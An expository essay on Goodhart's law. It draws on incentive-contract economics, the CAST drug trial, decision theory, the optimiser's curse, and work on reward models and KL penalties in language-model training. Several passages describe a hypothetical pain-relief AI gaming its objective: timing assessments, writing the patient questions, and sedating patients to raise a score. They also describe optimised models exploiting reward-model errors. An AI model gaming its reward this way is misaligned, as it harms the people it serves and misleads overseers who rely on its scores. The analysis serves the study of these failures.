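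Economists who study incentive pay have a way of measuring how far a target misdirects effort. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two parameters, distortion and risk. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, follow him in measuring distortion as an angle. We write down what one more unit of each activity adds to the true goal, as a vector $f$, and what it adds to the measure, as a vector $g$. On the ward, with treatment listed before recording and comfort standing in for the goal, $f = (1, 0)$ and $g = (1, 3)$. The cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them is

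$$\cos\theta = \frac{f \cdot g}{|f|\,|g|} = \frac{1 \times 1 + 0 \times 3}{1 \times \sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32,$$

so the angle is about 72 degrees. A cosine of 1 would mean that the measure credits each activity in proportion to what it contributes. At 0 the vectors are at right angles, and rewarding the measure gives no useful direction at all.

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, shows what the angle does to a contract. A worker receives a salary plus a bonus of $b$ for each point on the measure. Effort has a cost for him, which rises with the square of the effort he puts into each activity: $\tfrac{1}{2}a_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a_2^2$. He therefore chooses $a_1 = b g_1$ and $a_2 = b g_2$, which is to say that he works in proportion to what the measure credits. If neither side minds risk, the bonus that creates the most value for the two of them together is

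$$b^* = \frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta.$$

With the ward's numbers, $b^*$ is only 0.1. Suppose the hospital instead pays a bonus of 1 per point. A nurse then puts 1 unit of effort into treatment and 3 into recording. Comfort rises by 1, but her effort costs 5, so the scheme loses 4 and is worse than paying no bonus. At the best rate of 0.1, the scheme gains 0.05. If the hospital could pay for comfort itself, it would gain 0.5, ten times as much.

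Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derives this ratio for a worker who doesn't mind risk and whose activities are independent and equally demanding. The best scheme based on a measure then achieves a share of the ideal gain equal to the squared cosine, which here is one tenth. When the activities affect each other, Budde finds that the angle between $f$ and $g$ can be a poor guide, and that the relevant angle is between the effort people make under the scheme and the effort that would be best. In one of his examples, two activities make each other easier, and a measure with a squared cosine of one half achieves three quarters of the ideal gain. On the ward with ten units, by contrast, the cosine of 0.32 makes the comfort score look better than it is. Treatment and recording compete for the same units, so the hospital wants $(10,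 0)$ but gets $(0, 10)$, which is at right angles to it.

The hospital could not have found a good measure just by looking for one that had followed comfort closely in the past. Gibbons credits an earlier paper of Baker's with clearing up the persistent confusion on this point. His example is a division's accounting earnings and its firm's stock price, which may be highly correlated because both rise and fall with the business cycle. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager whose pay depends on them has no reason to do anything whose benefits will arrive later. Because the correlation comes mostly from events the manager does not control, it is a poor guide to the value of the incentive, which depends on what he does.

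The same is true of the ward. If comfort and scores vary mainly because some patients have had bigger operations than others, the two will be closely correlated however much the staff can alter the chart. The correlation could even have been perfect in the old records, because nobody had put any effort into recording. Those records therefore cannot show what effect such effort has.

A measure can also have a poor correlation with the goal and still be a good target. If an outside researcher telephoned one in twenty discharged patients to ask about their pain, the results would vary widely from month to month. But if staff could not influence who was called or what the patients said, they could improve the results only by treating pain, so the cosine would be 1. The noise would still make pay less predictable, which is the risk in Baker's pair of parameters, and it causes a separate problem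 when someone picks the highest of many scores.

Leaving a measure out of people's pay may not protect it from distortion. Kaarbøe and Olsen discuss Baker's example of a school system that gives standardised tests but does not reward teachers for the results, so that they won't teach to the test. Administrators may still take good results as a sign that a teacher is talented, which can lead to a higher salary later, or use the results to decide who teaches which class. Teachers then have a reason to raise scores even though nobody has announced a target.

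### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Doctors in the 1980s knew that patients who had frequent premature heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Many prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, hoping to prevent those deaths. The premature beats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about because it is quicker or easier to observe.

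The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether suppressing premature heartbeats would reduce deaths. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and a portable monitor had recorded at least six premature beats an hour. The investigators first checked that one of three drugs, encainide, flecainide or moricizine, suppressed a patient's premature beats. They then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which. The comparison therefore included only patients whose indicator the drugs could improve.

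In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim results for encainide and flecainide and was surprised to find that far more patients had died on the drugs than on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count, after an average of ten months, as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
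|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The biggest difference was in deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in the two groups, so doctors had little warning from their own patients. The investigators continued with moricizine in a second trial, CAST-II, which they also stopped early because of higher mortality, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report and literature review.

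If premature beats had been only a correlate of sudden death, with damaged heart muscle causing both, and the drugs had done nothing but suppress the beats, the two groups would have died at the same rate. The excess deaths mean that the drugs also affected survival in some other way, which the investigators could not identify. The result does not prove that premature beats never contribute to a death, since a small benefit from suppressing them could have been outweighed by a larger harm. In either case, a doctor watching the monitor would have seen fewer premature beats.

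The finding applies to a particular group of patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a review of the later evidence, notes that most had recently had a heart attack, and that only about a fifth had had a blocked artery reopened with a balloon and another fifth had had bypass surgery. It argues that guidelines then extended the warning to other kinds of heart disease without relevant data. This dispute over who should avoid flecainide does not change the conclusion about the surrogate in the trial's own patients.

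Some surrogates do work. In HIV infection, doctors measure the viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood. Antiretroviral drugs lower it, and patients whose viral load stays low have fewer serious infections and live longer, so regulators accept a lower load as evidence that a new drug works. Viral load is a reliable surrogate because the virus causes the illness by destroying immune cells called CD4 cells. The drugs stop the virus from multiplying, which both lowers the load and protects the patient. A drug could still suppress the virus and harm the patient in some other way, so trials also count deaths and side effects.

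The number of CD4 cells is also a useful indicator, and it rises when antiretroviral drugs work. Two large trials that reported in 2009, ESPRIT and SILCAAT, tested adding injections of interleukin-2, which makes these cells multiply. Patients who received the injections had higher CD4 counts than patients on antiretroviral drugs alone, but they did not have fewer serious illnesses or deaths. A higher count was therefore a much less useful sign when it came from the injections than when it came from controlling HIV. It makes little sense to call an indicator reliable without naming the treatments that will change it.

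### Managing the news

Philosophers met the same problem when they tried to say what makes a choice rational. One natural rule is to choose the action on which one would most expect good outcomes, given that one had chosen it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, separate this rule from another, on which one chooses the action that would bring about the best results. Roughly, and in Pearl's later notation, the two rules maximise

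$$V(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o) \quad \text{and} \quad U(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a))\,u(o).$$

The quantity $V$ measures how welcome the news of an action would be, while $U$ measures what the action can be expected to achieve.

In one of their cases, King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife, which would be unjust. He has read that kings are either charismatic or not, and that nothing can change this in adulthood. Charismatic kings tend to act justly and seldom face successful revolts. Kings without charisma often act unjustly and often lose their thrones, but their ignoble bearing provokes the revolts, not their unjust acts. Solomon does not know which kind of king he is. Abstaining would be good news, because it would be evidence that he is charismatic and likely to keep his throne, so the rule based on $V$ may favour abstaining. But abstaining would not make him any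 safer. David Lewis later described choosing in this way as an irrational policy of managing the news.

The manager with the porter does the same if he relies on the old records. A tidy cupboard appears to raise the chance of comfort from 0.45 to 0.85 according to $V$, but tidying makes no difference according to $U$. Defenders of the rule based on $V$ reply that he should take into account everything he knows, including why the cupboard is tidy and what is on the staff list. Once he knows how many nurses are on the shift, the state of the cupboard gives him no further information about the patients, and the two rules agree. This reply is fair for a well-informed manager, but a system trained only on records of cupboards and comfort would have no staff list.

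Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the causal variant with a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. They say the only way to avoid such mistakes is to get counterfactuals (claims about what would happen if one acted differently) right. They also warn that the right theory of counterfactuals would not be enough, because a system that learns about the world from data has little guarantee of learning to choose good actions unless the truth is among the hypotheses it started with.

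However, a system that maximises a correlated proxy need not make Solomon's mistake. The pain-relief system may predict that timing the assessments will leave patients as they were, but time them anyway because its objective is the score. The designers confused good news with good results when they chose that objective. Better causal knowledge would help a manager who wants his patients to be comfortable, but it would help this system find the recording tricks sooner.

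### When an indicator is a safe target

An indicator is a safe target if every available way of raising it also raises the good, either as a step towards raising the indicator or as a result of it. An effect such as the comfort score meets this condition if nothing can raise the score except by first making the patient more comfortable. A cause such as a dose of medicine meets it if every way of raising the dose leads to the good. A shared-cause correlate such as a tidy cupboard does not meet it even when the hospital hires nurses, because the nurses improve comfort and tidiness separately. Tidiness can still serve as a target if hiring nurses is the only way to get a tidy cupboard, but porters can usually tidy it too.

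Gibbons gives an example that comes close to meeting the condition. A company that installs car windscreens switched from paying salaries to paying for each windscreen installed, and output rose. The new scheme gave workers a reason to work harder, and it attracted and kept people who benefited from it. Gibbons thinks this worked because the job is narrowly defined and easy to monitor. A worker can't easily get credit for a windscreen without fitting it. At H. J. Heinz, by contrast, division managers received bonuses only if earnings had increased since the previous year. They shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services they had not yet received, so reported earnings grew steadily at some cost to the firm.

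The condition refers to the available actions, so an indicator can stop being a safe target without changing in any way. Suppose that the pain-relief system can only choose doses from a list of drugs that relieve pain without sedation, and that an independent nurse keeps the chart. The score is then a reasonable objective. If the hospital later lets the system schedule the assessments, or write the questions that patients answer, it has opened ways to a higher score that do not involve comfort. In the notation of optimisation, when the set of actions grows from $A$ to $A'$,

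$$\max_{a \in A'} \mathrm{score}(a) \;\geq\; \max_{a \in A} \mathrm{score}(a),$$

because every old action is still available. There is no such guarantee for comfort. When the ward's system could only treat, it reached a score of 10 and a comfort of 10. Adding the option of recording raised the best score to 30 and lowered comfort to zero.

The condition is stricter than it has to be in practice, because a way to raise the score without producing the good does no harm if producing the good raises the score more. If a unit of recording added only 0.9 to the score, a system that maximised the score would still spend all ten units on treatment. But if the system got slightly better at recording, so that a unit added 1.1, it would move all ten units to recording, and comfort would fall from 10 to 0. Baker's cosine would fall only from 0.74 to 0.67. The score would rise from 10 to 11, which would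 look like modest progress on a hospital's monthly report.

Testing offers only partial protection against this. A trial of the system at the 0.9 stage would have found comfort and scores rising together, which was true for what the system could do then. Cassidy Laidlaw's work on correlated proxies starts from a similar point, that a correlation is specific to the behaviour under which it was measured. Designers can try to list the ways of raising an indicator and block those that bypass the good, but they can block only the ones they think of. People often build optimising systems because they hope the system will find options they have missed.

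## Why the highest scores contain the most error

A health authority that uses the telephone survey of discharged patients to find the most comfortable ward will probably overestimate the winning ward's comfort, even though staff cannot rig the survey. That ward may have scored highest because the researcher happened to reach patients who had an easy recovery.

Manheim and Garrabrant's name for this is regressional Goodhart. In symbols,

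$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $M$ is the score, $G$ is how good the option really is and $\xi$ is the error. We can measure goodness from the average option, so that zero means average, and assume that the errors also average zero. A ward can get a high $M$ from a high $G$, a high $\xi$ or some of each, so anyone who picks the highest $M$ tends to pick a high $\xi$ as well.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decision-makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. They assumed unbiased estimates, so the error for any option picked in advance is zero on average. But the highest estimate is too high on average. The effect is largest when all the options are equally good, because then the estimates differ only in their errors. In that case, if the errors are independent and normally distributed with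 a standard deviation of 1, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overestimates the value of her choice by 0.54 standard deviations on average. With a gap of two standard deviations, she picks the best one 92 per cent of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction; an error in their original simulation had put the overestimates at 0.22 and 0.05. Errors that the options share also do less harm. If an oil company overestimates the oil in a field, its estimates for every plan to develop that field will be too high, but the mistake will not favour one plan over another.

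Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $c$ be the chosen option and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$M_c - G_c \;\geq\; M_c - G_b \;\geq\; M_b - G_b.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $b$ is at least as good as $c$, and the right-hand one holds because $c$ has the highest score. Which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so the error on $b$ averages zero. The error on $c$ therefore averages zero or more. The proof does not require normal distributions or independent errors.

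### Normally distributed errors

To say how good a high-scoring option is likely to be, we need to know how much goodness and error each vary. Suppose that they are independent and normally distributed, with variances $a$ and $b$. The expected goodness of an option with score $m$ is then

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{a}{a+b}\,m.$$

If goodness and error both have a variance of 1, the expected goodness of an option is half its score. An option that scores 4 has an expected goodness of 2 and an expected error of 2.

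The averages below are for the program that drafts replies to a letter and sends the highest-scoring one, with both variances set to 1.

| Replies drafted | Highest score | Goodness of the reply sent | Goodness of the best reply drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The error in the winning score grows from about 1.1 to 2.7 as the search grows. But the reply also gets better, so the extra drafting is worthwhile if it takes few resources. Pursuing the score further still serves the goal, so this is not proxy failure. The program's owner will be disappointed only if she expects a reply worth 5.4. If she had the winning reply scored again, with an independent error, she should expect a score of about 2.7.

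Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior estimate, using Bayes' rule. When the true values and errors are normally distributed, this means multiplying the score by the fraction above. If all the scores are equally noisy, the correction lowers the owner's expectations but doesn't change the ranking. If some scores are noisier than others, it can change the choice. Suppose a careful reader, whose errors have a variance of 0.25, gives one reply a 3, and a hasty reader, whose errors have a variance of 4, gives another a 5. The corrected values are 2.4 and 1, so the reply with the lower score is the better choice.

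The correction is only as good as its assumptions. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) is about companies that run many online experiments and adopt the changes that seem to work best. In the 2026 version's simulation of 10,000 experiments, the raw estimates are too high after selection, while the corrected ones are right on average. However, the simulated correction uses the true distribution of effects. Mudd and colleagues warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably most of all after selection. A reader of the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* worries that a correction based on earlier guesses could hide old mistakes.

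### Errors with a heavy tail

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$, so an occasional error is enormous. A program that scores replies might have heavy-tailed errors if its scores are nearly always sensible but absurdly high for a few odd strings of text.

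Suppose goodness is still normal, and goodness and the errors still each have a variance of 1, but the errors now follow a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's $t$ with three degrees of freedom, rescaled). Expected goodness then depends on the score very differently.

| Score | Expected goodness, normal error | Expected goodness, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
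| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 0.3 |

A reply could score 8 with a goodness of 4 and an error of 4, or with a goodness of 0 and an error of 8. If goodness and error are both normally distributed, the even split is almost nine million times as likely, because two fairly rare values together are much more likely than one extremely rare value. With the heavy-tailed error, the reply with a goodness of 0 is about 200 times as likely as the even split.

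With this error, the highest-scoring of 10,000 replies typically scores about 15 and is worth about 0.3, while the highest-scoring of ten would be worth about 1.1. A program that chooses from 10,000 drafts instead of ten therefore typically sends a worse reply. This is proxy failure caused by selection alone, since only the number of drafts has changed.

Bayes' rule would help the owner here too, but using it would mean preferring a reply that scored 3 to one that scored 15. She would need to know that the errors had a heavy tail, and she could hardly learn this from a few dozen ordinary replies, since most would have small errors under either distribution.

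### Weak, strong and benign forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the correlation between $G$ and $M$ within the top-scoring fraction of options changes as that fraction shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation falls to about zero, so that further selection on the score is useless, and strong if it becomes negative, so that further selection does harm. Most of their theorems assume that goodness and error are independent.

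| Goodness | Error | Result of tighter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The correlation reaches zero and expected goodness levels off |
| Normal | Normal | The correlation falls to zero, but extremely slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The correlation turns negative; expected goodness rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
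| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation turns negative |

A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the probability density falls as a fixed power of the size. When errors follow a power law and one exceeds some level, the expected excess is proportional to that level. A bad option needs a larger error than a good one to reach the top fraction, so if it does, it tends to score further above the threshold. Within the top fraction, the options with the highest scores are therefore worse on average, which explains the negative correlations.

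El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from the thick-tailed cases. If a score has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting a fraction smaller than about half may be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to about 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply to the worst tails and are not general limits. In their example where goodness also follows a power law, the harm begins only after far tighter selection.

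They also construct a case in which error depends on goodness and selection is disastrous. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of goodness, but their tail is thicker for worse options. As selection tightens, the highest scores come from worse and worse options, and the expected goodness of the selected options falls without limit.

Independence is often implausible, since an odd reply may be both bad and hard to score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption in two particular cases. In one of them, goodness and error are jointly normal with covariance $c$, and goodness has the larger variance. For a high threshold $m$, the expected goodness of the options above it is roughly

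$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

When $c = 0$, this is the earlier fraction. The correlation between score and goodness among the top options still falls to zero, but goodness rises without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart. The numerator, $a + c$, is the covariance of the score with goodness, so in the jointly normal case, selecting on a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal does not make that correlation negative.

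In the other case, goodness is exponentially distributed, so it cannot go below zero, and the error follows a power law and tends to be large when goodness is small. Selection then drives expected goodness to zero, the worst possible value. This happens faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a very large error is then possible only for an option with almost no goodness. The usual rule that heavier tails are worse is therefore reversed.

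The two papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call the law strong if expected goodness falls to its minimum, and weak if it stays below its maximum. A uniform goal with an independent power-law error is strong by the 2024 definition, because the correlation turns negative, but weak by the 2025 definition, because goodness only returns to the average.

### Penalising departures from the original behaviour

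Developers who train a language model against a reward model commonly add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The idea is to keep the system among the kinds of answer that the reward model can judge. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution of answers, $P$, and the original one, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

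Training then maximises the expected score minus $\beta$ times this divergence, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is zero if the model has not changed, and large if the model often gives answers that it would almost never have given before.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this safeguard fails if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed. The heavy-tailed error above illustrates the proof. About one answer in five billion from the original model would have an error over 1,000. Suppose a new model gives such answers one time in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least 10, at a divergence of only about 0.17. If it instead gives answers with errors over a million once in 100,000 times, its average score still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. With normal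 errors, giving answers with errors over 1,000 one time in a hundred would produce a divergence of about 5,000.

The average score can therefore rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If goodness has a light tail, a model with almost no divergence from the original must have almost the same expected goodness. The optimised model can then have an enormous score but be no better than the one the developers started with. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The proof assumes that the score depends only on the finished text and has a finite average under the original model, but not that goodness and error are independent.

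Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result under stronger assumptions. If goodness and error are independent and light-tailed, and goodness has no upper limit, then expected goodness grows without limit as the developers relax the KL penalty. The difference between heavy and light tails matters in much the same way when a system instead takes a random option from those scoring above a high threshold. If errors are independent of goodness and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the expected goodness of that option falls back to the average as the threshold rises.

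The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but training may not find them. The errors of real reward models may also be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They used each to score 30,000 random sequences of text, and used one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, although the result for one set of random sequences was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an extreme score, but found only modest scores on text that the original model would almost never write. Giving the best of these answers one time in a hundred would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence from the original model of more than 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out worse ones.

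Other researchers have nonetheless measured real quality falling as models optimise a reward model harder, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of value. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent. They describe a case in which only options of middling value, between −1 and 1, have error. This error is normally distributed, and so light-tailed, and it averages zero at every level of value. But middling options with a large positive error are far more common than options of very high value, so nearly all the very high scores go to options with a value of at most 1.

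### Measuring the right feature

None of these results depends on what the score measures. In the telephone survey, $G$ is comfort, a good-making feature, and the ward ranked first is still the one most likely to be overrated. A hospital that replaced its charts with direct readings of pain from the brain would have the same problem, on a smaller scale, if the readings contained any error. Choosing the right feature solves the problem of the porter in the linen cupboard, but the highest scores will still tend to be partly due to luck.

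Whether a system's objective is an indicator or a good-making feature affects its reasons to correct for error. A system whose objective is comfort has reason to treat a reading as evidence, and if it knows how its instrument fails, it will discount an implausibly high reading or take another one. If its objective is the reading itself, a 15 inflated by chance counts as much as an accurate 15, so the system has no reason to correct it. Naming the good-making feature as the objective therefore gives the system a reason to allow for error, though it still needs to know what errors to expect.

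### Accuracy where the optimiser looks

In the two tables of scores and goodness, the normal and heavy-tailed errors have the same variance, and the score has the same correlation with goodness, about 0.71. Someone who compared the two scoring methods by their average squared error would find no difference. But the highest-scoring of 10,000 replies has a goodness of 2.7 when the errors are normal and 0.3 when they are heavy-tailed.

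One participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about training AI systems on human judgements, puts the general point by saying that Goodhart's law is about "generalization, not approximation". On this view, a proxy can be slightly wrong everywhere without much harm, and the danger comes from proxies that are wildly wrong somewhere. The part about small errors is easy to prove. If the score is never more than $\delta$ away from goodness, and $c$ and $b$ are again the chosen and the truly best options, then

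$$G_c \;\geq\; M_c - \delta \;\geq\; M_b - \delta \;\geq\; G_b - 2\delta.$$

However hard the system searches, it loses at most $2\delta$.

The other participant objects that many Goodhart problems look like plain approximation. At twenty, he tried to read as many pages a day as possible, and he drifted towards light, quick books. Light books are not exotic, so it seems odd to say that the measure failed to generalise to them. The objection is fair against the slogan, but the example fits the underlying claim about accuracy. Page count was an especially poor measure of what he wanted when the books were light, and the target led him to those books.

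An optimiser also doesn't need a proxy that is accurate everywhere. As the dialogue acknowledges, a proxy may be badly wrong about options that both it and the true goal rate low. A scorer that gives a terrible reply −50 instead of −5 does no damage, because the program will not send that reply anyway, but a scorer that gives it +50 does. The proxy mainly needs to avoid scoring any bad option high enough to beat the good ones.

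El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation algorithm whose users' tastes drift towards whatever it has shown them. The satisfaction measure used for testing underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings, the measure correlates at 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. But the setting with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, has a real satisfaction of 986, while the best available setting has a real satisfaction of 56,539. They do not present this as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows that a measure can correlate well with real satisfaction overall and still be badly wrong about the option it ranks highest.

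The range of scores where accuracy matters also moves up as the program drafts more replies. In the example with normal errors, only about one reply in 5,000 scores above 5. Someone who checks the scoring on a hundred random replies will probably see none of these, but a program that drafts 10,000 replies will usually send one.

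## Objectives that name only some of what matters

Suppose the hospital replaces the comfort score with an instrument that reads every patient's pain without error and that nobody can tamper with, and sets the system to maximise comfort itself. Comfort is a good-making feature, so raising it makes the outcome better in that respect. A careful dose gives one patient 9 out of 10 for comfort and 8 for alertness. Deep sedation gives her 10 for comfort and 0 for alertness. The system sedates her for the extra point of comfort, because its objective leaves out alertness.

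Neth calls an objective that includes only some of the good-making features a subset proxy. The sedated patient's freedom from pain is part of a good outcome, not just a sign of one, but the designers left out her alertness. This omission can be harmful even though the objective doesn't reward drowsiness, because keeping a patient alert limits what the system can do about her pain, and the system scores better if it ignores that limit.

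### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world as a list of numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, with one number for each feature that people care about. The true utility $u(s)$ rises whenever any feature rises, and so does a cost function $C(s)$. A state is feasible if $C(s) \leq 0$ and each feature $s_i$ is at or above its lower bound $b_i$. For example, a patient can't be less alert than unconscious.

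The designer gives the system a proxy $\hat{u}$ that depends on only some of the features and rises with each of them. Starting from the present state, the system moves through feasible states, by any route, until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every feature left out of the proxy is at its lower bound there.

To prove this, suppose the system has settled on a state $s^*$ that maximises the proxy, but some unmentioned feature $k$ is still above its lower bound.

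1. Lower $k$ slightly. The proxy does not change, because it does not depend on $k$.
2. The cost falls, because it rises and falls with every feature.
3. Use the saving to raise a mentioned feature $j$ slightly. If the increase is small enough, the new state is still affordable.
4. The proxy is now higher than at $s^*$, so $s^*$ did not maximise it after all.

The argument works for every unmentioned feature that has any distance left to fall. It makes no difference how much people value the feature.

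Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising income, meaningful engagement, variety of reading and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. If each has a minimum of zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. Optimising a proxy made only of income and engagement, which are easier to measure than community well-being, leads to about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own plots, optimising any two of the features eventually leaves true utility lower than at the start.

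### Neth's example

Neth uses a case with two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x + y$, neither feature can fall below zero, and the feasible states satisfy

$$2^x + 2^y \leq 20.$$

Each further unit of a feature uses up twice as many resources as the last. The best state divides the resources equally, at about $(3.32, 3.32)$, with a utility of 6.64. Suppose that beauty is hard to measure and a system maximises $x$ alone. It must end at about $(4.25, 0)$, since $2^{4.25}$ is about 19. Here is one route it could take from $(2, 2)$.

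| State $(x, y)$ | Resources used | Proxy, $x$ | True utility, $x + y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| (4.17, 1) | 20 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0) | 20 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

At first the system uses spare resources, and true utility rises with the proxy. Once these run out, it can add happiness only by giving up beauty, and it gives up two units of beauty for a quarter of a unit of happiness. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025), a position paper on limits to AI optimisation, describes this as accepting arbitrarily large losses in omitted features for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. In Neth's example the loss is limited, because beauty cannot fall below zero.

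The final state is still slightly better than $(2, 2)$, which has a utility of 4. If the system had started at $(3, 3)$, with a utility of 6, people would have been better off leaving it switched off. The final state is the same in both cases, so whether the system does harm overall depends on how good the starting state was.

### When the minimum is bad

The theorem shows where unmentioned features end up, but not that this is bad. Suppose the constraint is $x + y \leq 5$, true utility is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$. The system drives $x$ to zero and reaches $(0, 5)$, which is also the best feasible state. A unit of $y$ uses the same amount of resources as a unit of $x$ and is worth twice as much, so people should want all the resources to go to $y$.

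Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition that Neth calls Compactness to identify when harm is certain. It requires that, for every level of true utility, the states that are within the resource limits and have at least that much utility form a compact set, ignoring the features' lower bounds. Here, a compact set is one that contains its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limits or makes the world undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds exactly when, for any subset proxy, any unmentioned feature and any level of utility, however low, maximising the proxy will take true utility down to that level if the feature's lower bound is low enough.

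Neth objects that the lower bound may not be low enough for the system to do harm. His example with happiness and beauty satisfies Compactness, but a system that starts at $(2, 2)$ increases utility, because beauty stops falling at zero. If beauty could fall to −1, Compactness would still hold, but the system would finish at about $(4.29, -1)$, with a utility of 3.29, and would do harm.

He also objects that the condition excludes reasonable utility functions. Suppose there is a limit to how bad things can get, so that utility never falls below zero. Then the set of feasible states with a utility of at least zero includes every feasible state, even those in which some feature is at minus a million, and is unbounded. To show that this has little to do with proxy failure, Neth passes $x + y$ through an S-shaped function that squeezes it between 0 and 1. The ranking of states, the best state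 and the state that the proxy leads to all stay the same, but Compactness now fails.

Neither objection applies to the theorem itself, which is about when the loss can be unlimited. But a hospital can fail its patients badly without an unlimited loss, so Compactness is a poor account of proxy failure in general.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if, in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one feature the proxy omits is above its lower bound. A system that maximises the proxy drives all the omitted features to their lower bounds, so it cannot reach any of these states.

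Minimal Balance does not follow from the omitted features being good. In one of Neth's own counterexamples, true utility is $x + 2y$, the proxy leaves out $x$, and the constraint is $2^{x+3} + 2^y \leq 20$. The best state is then about $(0, 3.58)$. More of $x$ would be good in itself, but under the constraint even a small increase in $x$ lowers $y$ enough to reduce true utility. Similarly, suppose a hospital patient would be in agony unless deeply sedated. Her best available outcome includes no alertness, and a system that maximises comfort will find it. For most patients, though, the best available outcome includes being awake, so Minimal Balance holds.

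Neth also supports the condition by comparing the features to people bargaining over limited resources. In a good settlement, the people without a representative would not all end up with nothing. The comparison is strong when the features are the well-being of different people, each of whom has a claim to be considered. It is weaker for comfort and alertness, because only the patient has a claim, and she might reasonably want all of one and none of the other.

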